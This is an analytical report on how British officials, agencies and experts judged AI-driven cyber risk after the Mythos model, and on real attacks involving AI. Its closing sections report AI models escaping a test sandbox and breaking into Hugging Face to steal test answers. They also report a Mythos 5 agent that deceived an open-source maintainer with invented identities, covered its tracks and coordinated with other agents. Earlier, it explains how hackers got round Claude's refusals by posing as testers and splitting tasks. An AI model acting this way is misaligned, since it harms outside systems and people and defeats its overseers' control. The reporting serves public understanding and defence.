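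The comparison with a skilled practitioner goes beyond what AISI's tests showed. Even the stronger version of Mythos Preview failed four of its ten attempts at The Last Ones. The claim about speed and cost is easier to defend. The authorities wanted firms to fix many more flaws at once, with automation where appropriate, and to be ready for flaws in their suppliers' software. But they said they were only bringing together existing messages and did not intend to set new expectations.

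### Ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, addressed an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), to every business in the country on 15 April. They wrote that the most serious attacks had long relied on a few highly skilled criminals, and that this was now changing. They said criminals would go after "ordinary companies, of every size, in every sector", and asked businesses to plan for AI models' abilities to increase rapidly over the next year.

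They also wrote that these abilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, compared with about sixfold at AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months and just under threefold at the old figure of eight. These rates describe the length of the tasks a model can complete, so they don't mean that the number of attacks would double every four months, though a business leader could easily have read the letter that way.

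The following week Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the "urgent challenge" of AI. Ofcom and the ministers were describing the same AISI test, but Ofcom called Mythos "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting flaws, while the ministers called it "substantially more capable" at cyber offence.

Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, called models such as Mythos "warning shots" in an interview for Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026), and said that the time organisations have to apply critical patches was falling from days to minutes. But he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because the models were exposing more flaws rather than inventing new kinds of attack. In a blog post published with the ministers' letter, he wrote that the models' ability to find flaws "can ultimately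 be a good thing for our cyber security", as quoted in The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*.

On 1 May Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told all organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovers flaws that have built up over decades. He gave no date. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, he feared that attackers would exploit those flaws on a large scale. He advised organisations to patch internet-facing systems first, turn on automatic updates, and replace equipment too old to patch, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*.

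The patch wave Whitehouse described would result partly from what Babuta recommended. If software companies use AI to find and fix thousands of flaws in their own products, which Babuta saw as good news, every customer, including hospital IT departments, will have thousands of fixes to install.

The government also made the optimistic case. At CYBERUK, its annual security conference in April, Jarvis asked AI companies to help build systems that would find and fix flaws in critical networks by themselves. The government's announcement of the speech calls this a "generational endeavour", so Jarvis evidently didn't expect it soon. In June the NCSC's operations director told a London trade fair that government teams were already finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*.

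### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June, the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. In the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026), they wrote that AI lowers barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. They expected the leading models to exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

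It isn't clear what the agencies expected within months. The preceding sentence is about models surpassing expectations and transforming cyber security, which could mean almost anything from a better test score to a wave of break-ins. *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, took it to mean that the risk to businesses and governments would probably rise over the coming months. The headline of Fadilpašić's *'Act now'* (2026), a TechRadar news story, said that AI models "specialized for cyber attacks" were only months away. The agencies hadn't mentioned specialised models, and the model that worried people most was a general one.

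The agency heads recommended five actions: connect fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, restrict who can log in to what, and rehearse for incidents. They acknowledged that none of these was new. They also urged organisations to use AI to defend themselves. They wrote that AI would improve defence "over time", but described the acceleration of attacks in the present tense.

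### The Bloomsbury forecast

The Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, a London think tank, published *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) on 28 April. Of the more alarmed commentary, this paper came closest to a checkable forecast, because it divides the future into three periods and gives a likelihood for each development.

Chmura thought it highly likely that, in the first three months, organisations with access to models like Mythos would find many more flaws, and likely that they would struggle to patch them all. Chmura also saw a "realistic possibility" that large AI-driven attacks would not surge immediately, because only trusted organisations had the models. Between three and twelve months, other developers would probably catch up, and criminals and other groups outside government would probably play a larger part in sophisticated attacks.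 After a year, a lasting rise in risk was highly likely.

The forecast is less consistent on its central claim. In the summary, Chmura calls a rise in the exploitation of known but unpatched flaws "likely" over the coming months, with a risk of serious disruption to critical infrastructure. In the detailed forecast, he calls the same rise only a "realistic possibility" and puts it three to twelve months away. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "likely" means a 55–75% chance and "realistic possibility" means 40–50%. If Chmura used the terms in this sense, the rise is more likely than not according to the summary, but not according to the detailed forecast.

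The forecast's reasoning is sound, because finding flaws was becoming easier while patching remained slow. Chmura expected Project Glasswing to give well-resourced organisations a temporary advantage and to help everyone else much less.

### How the press and other commentators told it

Some of the most dramatic claims came from people summarising other people's warnings. City AM's *Bank of England* reported that Bailey had suggested Mythos threatened the world economy as much as the war in Iran. In the quote it printed, he only called Mythos a more recent challenge than the events in the Gulf. ICAEW's *Cyber* (2026), a news roundup for British accountants, described a scenario in which criminals obtain such a model and systems around the world "could be crippled in a matter of hours". It didn't attribute the scenario to anyone, and hedged it with the word "supposedly".

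In *Claude Mythos forces the conversation on defensive AI*, a contributor to Computer Weekly's Security Think Tank, a panel of security professionals, called Mythos a "paradigm shift" in the economics of an attack. The contributor noted that the time attackers take to exploit a flaw had fallen from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours. Mythos can't have caused much of that thousandfold drop, since only a few dozen organisations had the model. The figure shows that patching was already too slow before Anthropic announced Mythos.

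Bailey thought some of the later commentary went too far. In July the Daily Mail published an article by Connor Axiotes that called AI humanity's "most awesome creation since the atom bomb". In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey (2026) agreed that the risk of attacks was serious but called a claim that the Bank's own defences were unsophisticated "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous". But by September he was telling G20 finance ministers that advanced AI was "the most immediate concern" for financial stability and that organisations should prepare for breaches at several firms at once, according to CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*.

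### A security company's poll

CybaVerse, a British company that sells security services, questioned 141 professionals at the Infosecurity Europe trade fair in June. Greenberg, in *9 in 10 Cyber Leader Think Mythos Will Increase Cyber Risk*, gives these results:

| Statement about advanced AI | Agreed |
|---|---:|
| It could increase their organisation's exposure to cyber risk | 87% |
| It will greatly reduce the time attackers need to find and exploit flaws | 86% |
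| Cybercriminals will eventually turn an advanced AI platform into a weapon | 75% |
| They are not confident their organisation can afford the extra patching | 68% |
| Hype about Mythos makes organisations focus too much on the number of flaws | 60% |

The poll is weak evidence that the profession was alarmed. People who stop to answer a vendor's questions at a trade fair aren't a random sample, so the usual margin of error, about six percentage points for the 87%, understates the uncertainty. The wording is a bigger problem, because Babuta could have agreed that AI "could" increase a company's exposure, since he accepted that Mythos can exploit unknown flaws by itself. In the headline, "could" became "will". Greenberg also wrote that most respondents expected AI to amplify risk "rather than reduce it", but none of the published questions was about how the benefits compare with the harms.

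The answer about patching is more useful, because respondents know something about their own budgets. The question about hype suits the business of CybaVerse, whose chief executive, Oliver Spence, used the results to argue that organisations should get better at deciding which flaws to fix first. Even so, a majority of these supposedly alarmed professionals thought the hype about Mythos was distorting priorities.

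### Those who thought the alarm overdone

Many of the calmest commentators deal with attacks and flaws for a living. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that finding flaws had never been the problem. "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix," he said. In The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), a Reuters article of 20 May, the former FBI official Cynthia Kaiser said that most threats still didn't rely on AI. Criminals were already completing ransomware attacks, in which they lock up a victim's data and demand payment, in under an hour. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but said that what people knew did not justify the public response. His remarks to Reuters also appear in Yellow's *Security Experts Pour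 Cold Water On Claude Mythos Hacking Apocalypse*.

Other members of the Security Think Tank took similar positions. One made the case stated in the headline of Computer Weekly's *The truth about Claude Mythos is less dramatic than it seems*. Another wrote in Computer Weekly's *Mythos is turning up the heat on risk, not rewriting the rules* that the reality is "somewhere in between" a leap in risk and the next step in a familiar trend. CIISec's *Is Anthropic’s Mythos a security reckoning*, a blog post from a British professional body, adds that a model can judge a flaw's technical severity but can't easily tell whether the flaw matters to a particular business. A serious flaw may not be worth an urgent fix if the machine holds nothing valuable and nobody outside can reach it.

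These objections are mostly right about defence, but Lindner's also gives a reason for concern. If companies leave many known flaws unfixed, a model that can turn those flaws into working attacks puts them at greater risk. Criminals' success without AI isn't very reassuring either, since AI could make them faster still.

The commentator Cal Newport was more dismissive. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he argued that people should discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until somebody could verify them independently. That is a sensible rule, but AISI had published its own tests on 13 April, which confirmed that Mythos was better than earlier models at attacking networks.

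Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor who was the NCSC's first chief executive, took a middle position. He told The Record that AISI had brought "much needed rigorous realism to the frenzy", and compared Mythos to a brilliant striker who had so far played only against teams without a goalkeeper. But he also accepted that AI's hacking ability was growing faster than people had thought. He wanted organisations to improve their defences while access to the model was still restricted.

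### Who gained from alarm, and who from calm?

Alarm helps security firms sell their services. CybaVerse got its name into the news with its poll, and the security firm NCC Group promised advice on a "further acceleration in cyber risk" in its *Mythos* (2026) webinar when its clients were asking for something like Mythos.

But Mythos also threatened the security industry. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found that the shares of several security companies fell sharply against the wider market when Anthropic announced the model. Many people concluded that investors expected AI to replace the companies' products. Contrast Security and Semgrep both sell tools for finding flaws in software, so Lindner and Evans had a commercial reason to say that a better flaw-finder changes less than people think. Kaiser's employer,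 Halcyon, sells protection against ransomware, the threat she said was already serious without AI. These commercial interests don't make them wrong, and the backlog in open-source software supports Lindner's view.

Anthropic gained from both sides of the argument, because the danger made its model look exceptional and Project Glasswing made the company look responsible. TechCentral, which also carried the Reuters analysis, reported that the response had amplified "both the perceived threat and the company's stature". Babuta made the same case for defensive use that Anthropic made for its product, although he had no obvious commercial reason to do so.

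Regulators and ministers don't sell anything, but they would be in trouble if a bank collapsed after an attack they had failed to warn about, and in much less trouble if they warned too strongly. Kendall and Jarvis also had a cyber security bill before Parliament and used their letter to praise the government's own AI institute. University researchers like Collier, whose study criticised both the excitement about AI and the companies that sell it, probably had the least to gain from either side.

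### Which attackers did they have in mind?

Collier was talking about members of crime forums, most of them small-time. The ministers were also talking about criminals but thought that AI was removing the need for rare skills. The heads of the Five Eyes agencies wrote of "malicious actors", which could mean anyone from teenagers to foreign armies, and Vickers's interviewees were worried about Chinese state hackers. Much of the disagreement disappears once each claim is applied only to the group it was about, because AI can make a state agency much more dangerous without helping a beginner on a forum.

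The ministers and Collier disagree about criminals, however, and the government's own specialists were closer to Collier. Before Mythos, an NCSC assessment of the period to 2027 expected that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. Other groups would make do with commercial and open-source models. Whitehouse's warning in May was still about AI in the hands of "sufficiently skilled and knowledgeable individuals".

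The ministers had newer evidence than Collier, whose study ended in 2025. But the AISI tests they cited didn't involve beginners, so neither side could show what an unskilled criminal would do with a model as strong as Mythos.

### How soon, and who would have the models?

Collier looked back at three years of forum posts, and Babuta described something companies could already do. The ministers looked a year ahead, the Five Eyes agencies some months, and Chmura more than a year. Collier's "little impact to date" and the agencies' "months" could both be correct, because a study of the past can refute a forecast only if conditions stay the same, and the agencies argued that conditions were changing.

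Babuta's optimism depends on defenders having access to the best tools. American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* reported a worry among technology leaders that restricting those tools could give attackers an early advantage, because most defenders would have to wait too. Chmura expected restrictions to work for a few months and then weaken as competitors caught up. But two days after that forecast, AISI published tests showing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already about as good as the first version of Mythos Preview.

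Cost was another barrier. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, which would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with several other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest. Those figures are per attempt. Mythos Preview initially succeeded in three in ten attempts on The Last Ones, and at that rate each success would cost about $17,000 to $33,000 on average. The cheapest models save money only if they can finish the attack. But Aldasoro and colleagues were right that costs would fall. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was completing AISI's much harder range for far less.

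### How fast did they think patches spread?

The alarmed side's strongest point was that patching is slow. Babuta spoke of finding flaws rapidly and patching them, but did not mention how long patching takes. Spence cited figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that the median time to fix a flaw had risen to 43 days. If attackers can exploit a newly public flaw in 20 hours, a typical organisation in Verizon's data is exposed for about six weeks. Vickers cited a 2025 report that companies with more than 1,000 employees still hadn't fixed 45% of the flaws discovered over a 12-month period.

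The public sector also has a problem with old technology, some of which nobody can patch. Old technology made up 28% of the systems in British central government departments in 2024, according to a government review that Vickers cites. The share ranged from 10% to 50% in NHS trusts and from 10% to 70% in police forces.

The number of patches to install was also growing. Aldasoro and colleagues counted almost 20 newly published critical flaws a day after 1 April 2026, compared with about ten a day from 2022 to 2025. They warn that such counts also reflect growth in the software industry and the research community, but defenders still have about twice as many flaws to deal with.

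Babuta could reply that AI will eventually speed up patching too. Similarly, Joyce Hakmeh of Chatham House told Vickers that if developers use these models to write more secure software in the first place, "that starts changing the equation quite considerably". This is a good reason for long-term optimism, but it does little to help a police force with twenty-year-old software.

### What did they tell organisations to do?

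Babuta, the Five Eyes agencies and the British financial authorities all warned about AI but also saw a role for it in defence. Babuta told companies to run the models on their own systems. The Five Eyes agencies recommended AI for finding flaws, watching for unusual behaviour and responding to incidents, and the financial authorities suggested that firms consider AI-enabled defences.

Kendall and Jarvis asked businesses to discuss cyber security regularly at board level, get certified under Cyber Essentials (a government-backed scheme covering basics such as updates and passwords), and sign up for the NCSC's free warnings of possible attacks. None of these steps involves AI. This advice suits most of their audience better than Babuta's would. A software company or a large bank can scan and fix its own code, but a builders' merchant with 30 employees writes no code and needs to install other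 people's patches and keep a backup.

The Five Eyes agencies also told organisations to assume that some attacks would succeed, and to practise containing them and restoring systems. The optimists' printed remarks did not cover this. Kendall and Jarvis likewise asked companies to rehearse for a serious incident. Even a company that follows Babuta's advice perfectly will need this preparation, because its suppliers may not have followed it.

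## Have such models been involved in real attacks?

Yes, but the clearest cases involving models as strong as Mythos happened during tests, with no criminal directing them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to trick a real programmer into accepting malicious code during a test at AISI. Spies and criminals have also used AI in many successful break-ins since late 2025, but the models were usually weaker or investigators couldn't identify them. In November 2026, Google reported what it believed was the first attack in which hackers had AI carry out every step.

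### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

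Claude's training should have made it refuse to help. The hackers got round this by claiming they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Copies of Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they took. People chose the targets and approved the major steps. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

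Many security professionals were unimpressed. They thought it was unclear what the AI had contributed, according to Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Some suspected Anthropic of playing down the role humans played, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

The percentage is a poor guide to who mattered. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, but the person used those minutes to decide whether to go ahead with the break-in. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. Most of their tools were ordinary open-source ones. The case is good evidence that AI can save skilled hackers a lot of labour,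 but it doesn't show that these hackers entered any network they couldn't have entered without it.

### Criminals with a zero-day

Hughes and colleagues found no credible account on the forums of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability. But in May 2026, the month Computer Weekly reported on Collier's talk, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who had probably used AI to find one.

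The criminals were planning a mass attack through an unknown flaw in a popular program for managing computers over the web. The flaw let them skip the second login check, although they still needed a valid password. Google reported the flaw to the program's maker, which issued a patch. Google thinks this may have prevented the attack. The criminals also made errors that probably interfered with their exploit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

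Google did not name the criminals, but it was highly confident that an AI model had helped them find the flaw and exploit it. The exploit code had a textbook layout, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. Google's better argument that a model found the flaw is that it was a mistake in the program's logic, which models are good at spotting and older automated tools tend to miss. Google thought it unlikely that the criminals had used Mythos, according to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*.

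### What Anthropic found among its own users

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes hacking campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of them did considerable damage:

| Attackers | What they used Claude for | What they took |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Running phishing campaigns, and rebuilding malicious software whenever a security product detected it | Mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts; more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency |
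| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group | Exploring victims' systems and extracting data | More than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searching for unknown flaws around the clock, and scouting government networks | Student data from an education company; citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency |
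| A French-speaking political activist | Writing an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, and managing a team of AI agents | About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

Anthropic was less certain about who some of these people were than it had been about the Chinese group in 2025. It said the Russian speaker's methods and targets were "consistent with" state espionage and with earlier public reports on the group Midnight Blizzard. In July, Microsoft had described how the same group attacked hotel guests through their Wi-Fi, so Anthropic isn't the only source for that part of the account.

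The cases only partly support Anthropic's conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", which CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) repeated in its headline. One of the Chinese students had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and the activist had built a custom scanner. None of these attackers much resembles the beginners on Collier's forums.

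However, these attackers seem to have needed much less skill for each victim. They often gave Claude a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of companies, without understanding the companies' systems. In one ShinyHunters case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting over 2,100 login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. A login token proves to a website that someone has already signed in, so a thief can use it to get into the account without the password.

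Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and it says they aren't typical. It also studied a broader group of 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to make offensive tools such as malicious software, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how many criminals use AI, because the sample includes only people Anthropic had already caught. Anthropic (2026) concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they organise AI agents, and no longer by their technical skill. If that is right, Collier's reassurance will weaken as ready-made software for organising agents spreads. One such program, PentAGI, is already free to download.

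Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or its Fable models. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, but never got access to it. This is some evidence that withholding Mythos worked. But Anthropic can only report misuse it has noticed, and several of these attackers hid by using other people's accounts. The activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which are passwords that let a program use an AI model at the owner's expense. An attacker who stole a trusted customer's key could use a restricted model in the same way.

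### From patch to attack

Attackers moved quickly towards automation, according to Google's reports. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. By September 2026, Google had seen a criminal use an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours. The attack captured thousands of credentials, according to ITPro. But Google said that month it had not yet seen anyone use a fully automated attack system on real targets.

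Such models had been involved in real attacks by November. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system that Google found on an exposed server and named "exploit_agent". When the maker of a popular web application releases a patch, the system compares the old and new code, identifies the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. Google thinks attackers may prefer this old technique to searching for zero-days, because a patch shows them where to look.

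The same server held data from victims, which pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The attribution is thin, because Google based it on Russian-language comments in the code and didn't name a group or a state (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Someone else could have bought or copied the software. "Fully automated" also needs qualifying, because a person still had to install the system and give it access to AI models, though nobody had to approve each attack.

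Google adds that such systems leave a noisy trail, which makes them easier to detect. That helps companies with staff to watch for it.

The most widespread damage came from attacks on PaperCut, an Australian program for managing office printers. In late August, attackers exploited two previously unknown flaws in it. Once the flaws were public, security researchers used AI models to produce working exploits within a day. Three days later, another campaign began and hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, a security company that tracked this campaign, believes the attackers used AI to build their exploits. In one case, they gained control of a whole network's accounts within minutes.

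Nobody has publicly named the attackers, and the first ones may have found the flaws without AI. The model probably helped by making the attackers faster. A four-day gap is alarming mainly because so many organisations take weeks to install a patch. Most of PaperCut's customers had to rely on the company to follow Babuta's advice to find flaws early, but they needed to install its patch themselves that week.

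In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, said that well-resourced states still have an edge in long, targeted operations. For smaller criminal groups, he said, AI cuts the cost of work that might once have required a specialist. This view is closer to the ministers' warning in April than to the forum study.

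### Are attacks becoming more common?

Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026. The monthly figure had been 11 earlier in the year and averaged eight in 2025.

That is a large increase, and chance is unlikely to explain all of it. If exploited zero-days appeared independently at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 440. But they come in clusters, since one campaign may use several, as the PaperCut attackers did. August may also have drawn attention because it was the worst month. The figure for "earlier in 2026" seems to combine the months before and after Anthropic announced Mythos, so it doesn't show when the increase began.

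Even a lasting rise wouldn't show that attackers were using AI to find flaws. Google can only count attacks that somebody has noticed, and defenders who now use AI to search their records for signs of a break-in may be catching attacks they would have missed in 2025. Spies may also be rushing to use exploits they have held for years, since Tuncdogan points out that defenders' scans can deprive them of these. An agency that expects defenders to find its secret flaw with Mythos next month has a good reason to exploit that flaw now. The defenders' use of AI would then have caused the attack.

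A flat total of zero-days wouldn't show that AI made no difference, either. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen passwords or keys, and "exploit_agent" works on flaws that already have a patch. Attacks of these kinds don't add to the total, however much damage they do. Defenders' patches could also be preventing about as many attacks as AI makes possible.

Ransomware totals are even harder to interpret. Many victims don't disclose attacks, and the number of attacks can fall for months after police arrest a major gang. A strict count of ransomware could also miss some of the best-documented crimes involving AI, because ShinyHunters' affiliates steal data and threaten to publish it without necessarily locking anyone's computers.

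Speed is a little easier to measure, but the measurements can also mislead. Patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, came out on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them didn't work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. Counting published exploits would have greatly overstated the danger.

The published cases come mostly from Google and Anthropic, which see different parts of the problem and choose what to report. These cases show that AI-assisted attacks happen and do harm, but not what share of all attacks involve AI. Investigators would provide more useful evidence if they recorded AI's role in every break-in they examined, including those where they found none.

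### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, announced that an AI system had broken into part of its network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the system worked on its own from start to finish and took many thousands of actions. The company did not know who was responsible and reported the break-in to the police.

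Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit real flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do. The test system had no direct connection to the internet, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in supporting software and used it to get online. They then worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its servers to get them. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the work, according to OpenAI's later technical report.

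The models accessed some of Hugging Face's internal data and several of its passwords and keys. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and data. OpenAI later discovered that they had also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. OpenAI shut down the research model, tightened its controls and asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess what the models had done.

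Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, Schneier said that OpenAI had "screwed up really badly" and that the lack of arrests for illegal hacking was a test of the company's power. California has since sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking that summer, CyberScoop reported.

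The break-in partly answers how the models would fare against a real company's defenses, which AISI's tests left open. Hugging Face had a real security team, and the models got in without seeing the source code of the systems they attacked. The team detected the models and removed them with the help of its own AI tools, but only after they had spent a weekend moving through several parts of the network. The incident shows that the skills AISI measured on simulated networks also work on a real one, though a single case can't establish how often a security team would defeat such an attack.

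The attack also exposed a weakness in the case for defensive AI. Hugging Face tried to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events from it with leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because the record was full of real attack commands. The team had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. SANS, which trains security professionals, advises other defenders to have such a model ready. Hughes and colleagues had good reasons to defend guardrails, but in this case guardrails hindered the victim, while the attacking models ran with reduced guardrails.

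### AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions

A week after OpenAI's announcement, AISI found that one of its own tests had gone wrong. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

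The agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the contribution, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

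The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says a few of the actions had limited effects outside the test. It briefed the NCSC the same day, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, and worked with the code-sharing site GitHub to remove what the agent left there. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI, and some attempts to compromise outsiders' systems succeeded.

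AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert. Much of that alertness came from volunteer maintainers, a group already overloaded with AI-generated bug reports. A tired maintainer with fifty reports to read is more likely to accept plausible code.

How much the models were to blame is debatable. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, switched off the companies' safeguards and told them to break into a set of networks. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately. Schneier thought the models had gone well beyond the assignment without doing anything explicitly forbidden, and compared them to a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

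Better instructions would probably have prevented some of this. But the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly, and vague instructions don't explain why it covered its tracks when confronted. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Some commentators suspected that the companies' disclosures were publicity stunts. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, because it has no model to sell and had to admit that it hadn't watched its own test closely enough.

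### Attacks that nobody ordered

Babuta's argument is about defenders racing to fix flaws before attackers use them. It partly applies to the July incidents, since the models got into Hugging Face through flaws that an earlier scan might have found. But OpenAI had some of the strongest models in the world for finding such flaws, and it missed one in its own test system. More defensive work with these models also means more agents with hacking skills, a difficult goal and little supervision. A company that scans its own code will normally keep the safeguards on and set a narrower task, so its risk should be much lower than AISI's, though not zero.

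The forum study's reassurance doesn't apply to these incidents. It rests on criminals' lack of skill and on guardrails, but no criminal took part, and the testers had turned the guardrails down or off. The study's extended data ended on 10 July, and the models were probably inside Hugging Face's network that same weekend. They did break loose, but they didn't seize critical infrastructure as they would have in the scenario that Hughes and colleagues had likened to science fiction.

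Beaumont's remark about keeping such systems under meaningful human control addresses this kind of risk. The July incidents, one of which happened at his own institute, support it much better than the simulated attack he described in May. In those incidents, models pursued an assigned goal too far rather than choosing a harmful goal for themselves, though the difference may not matter to the owner of a hacked server. AISI now advises testers to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions and to limit in advance what it can reach.
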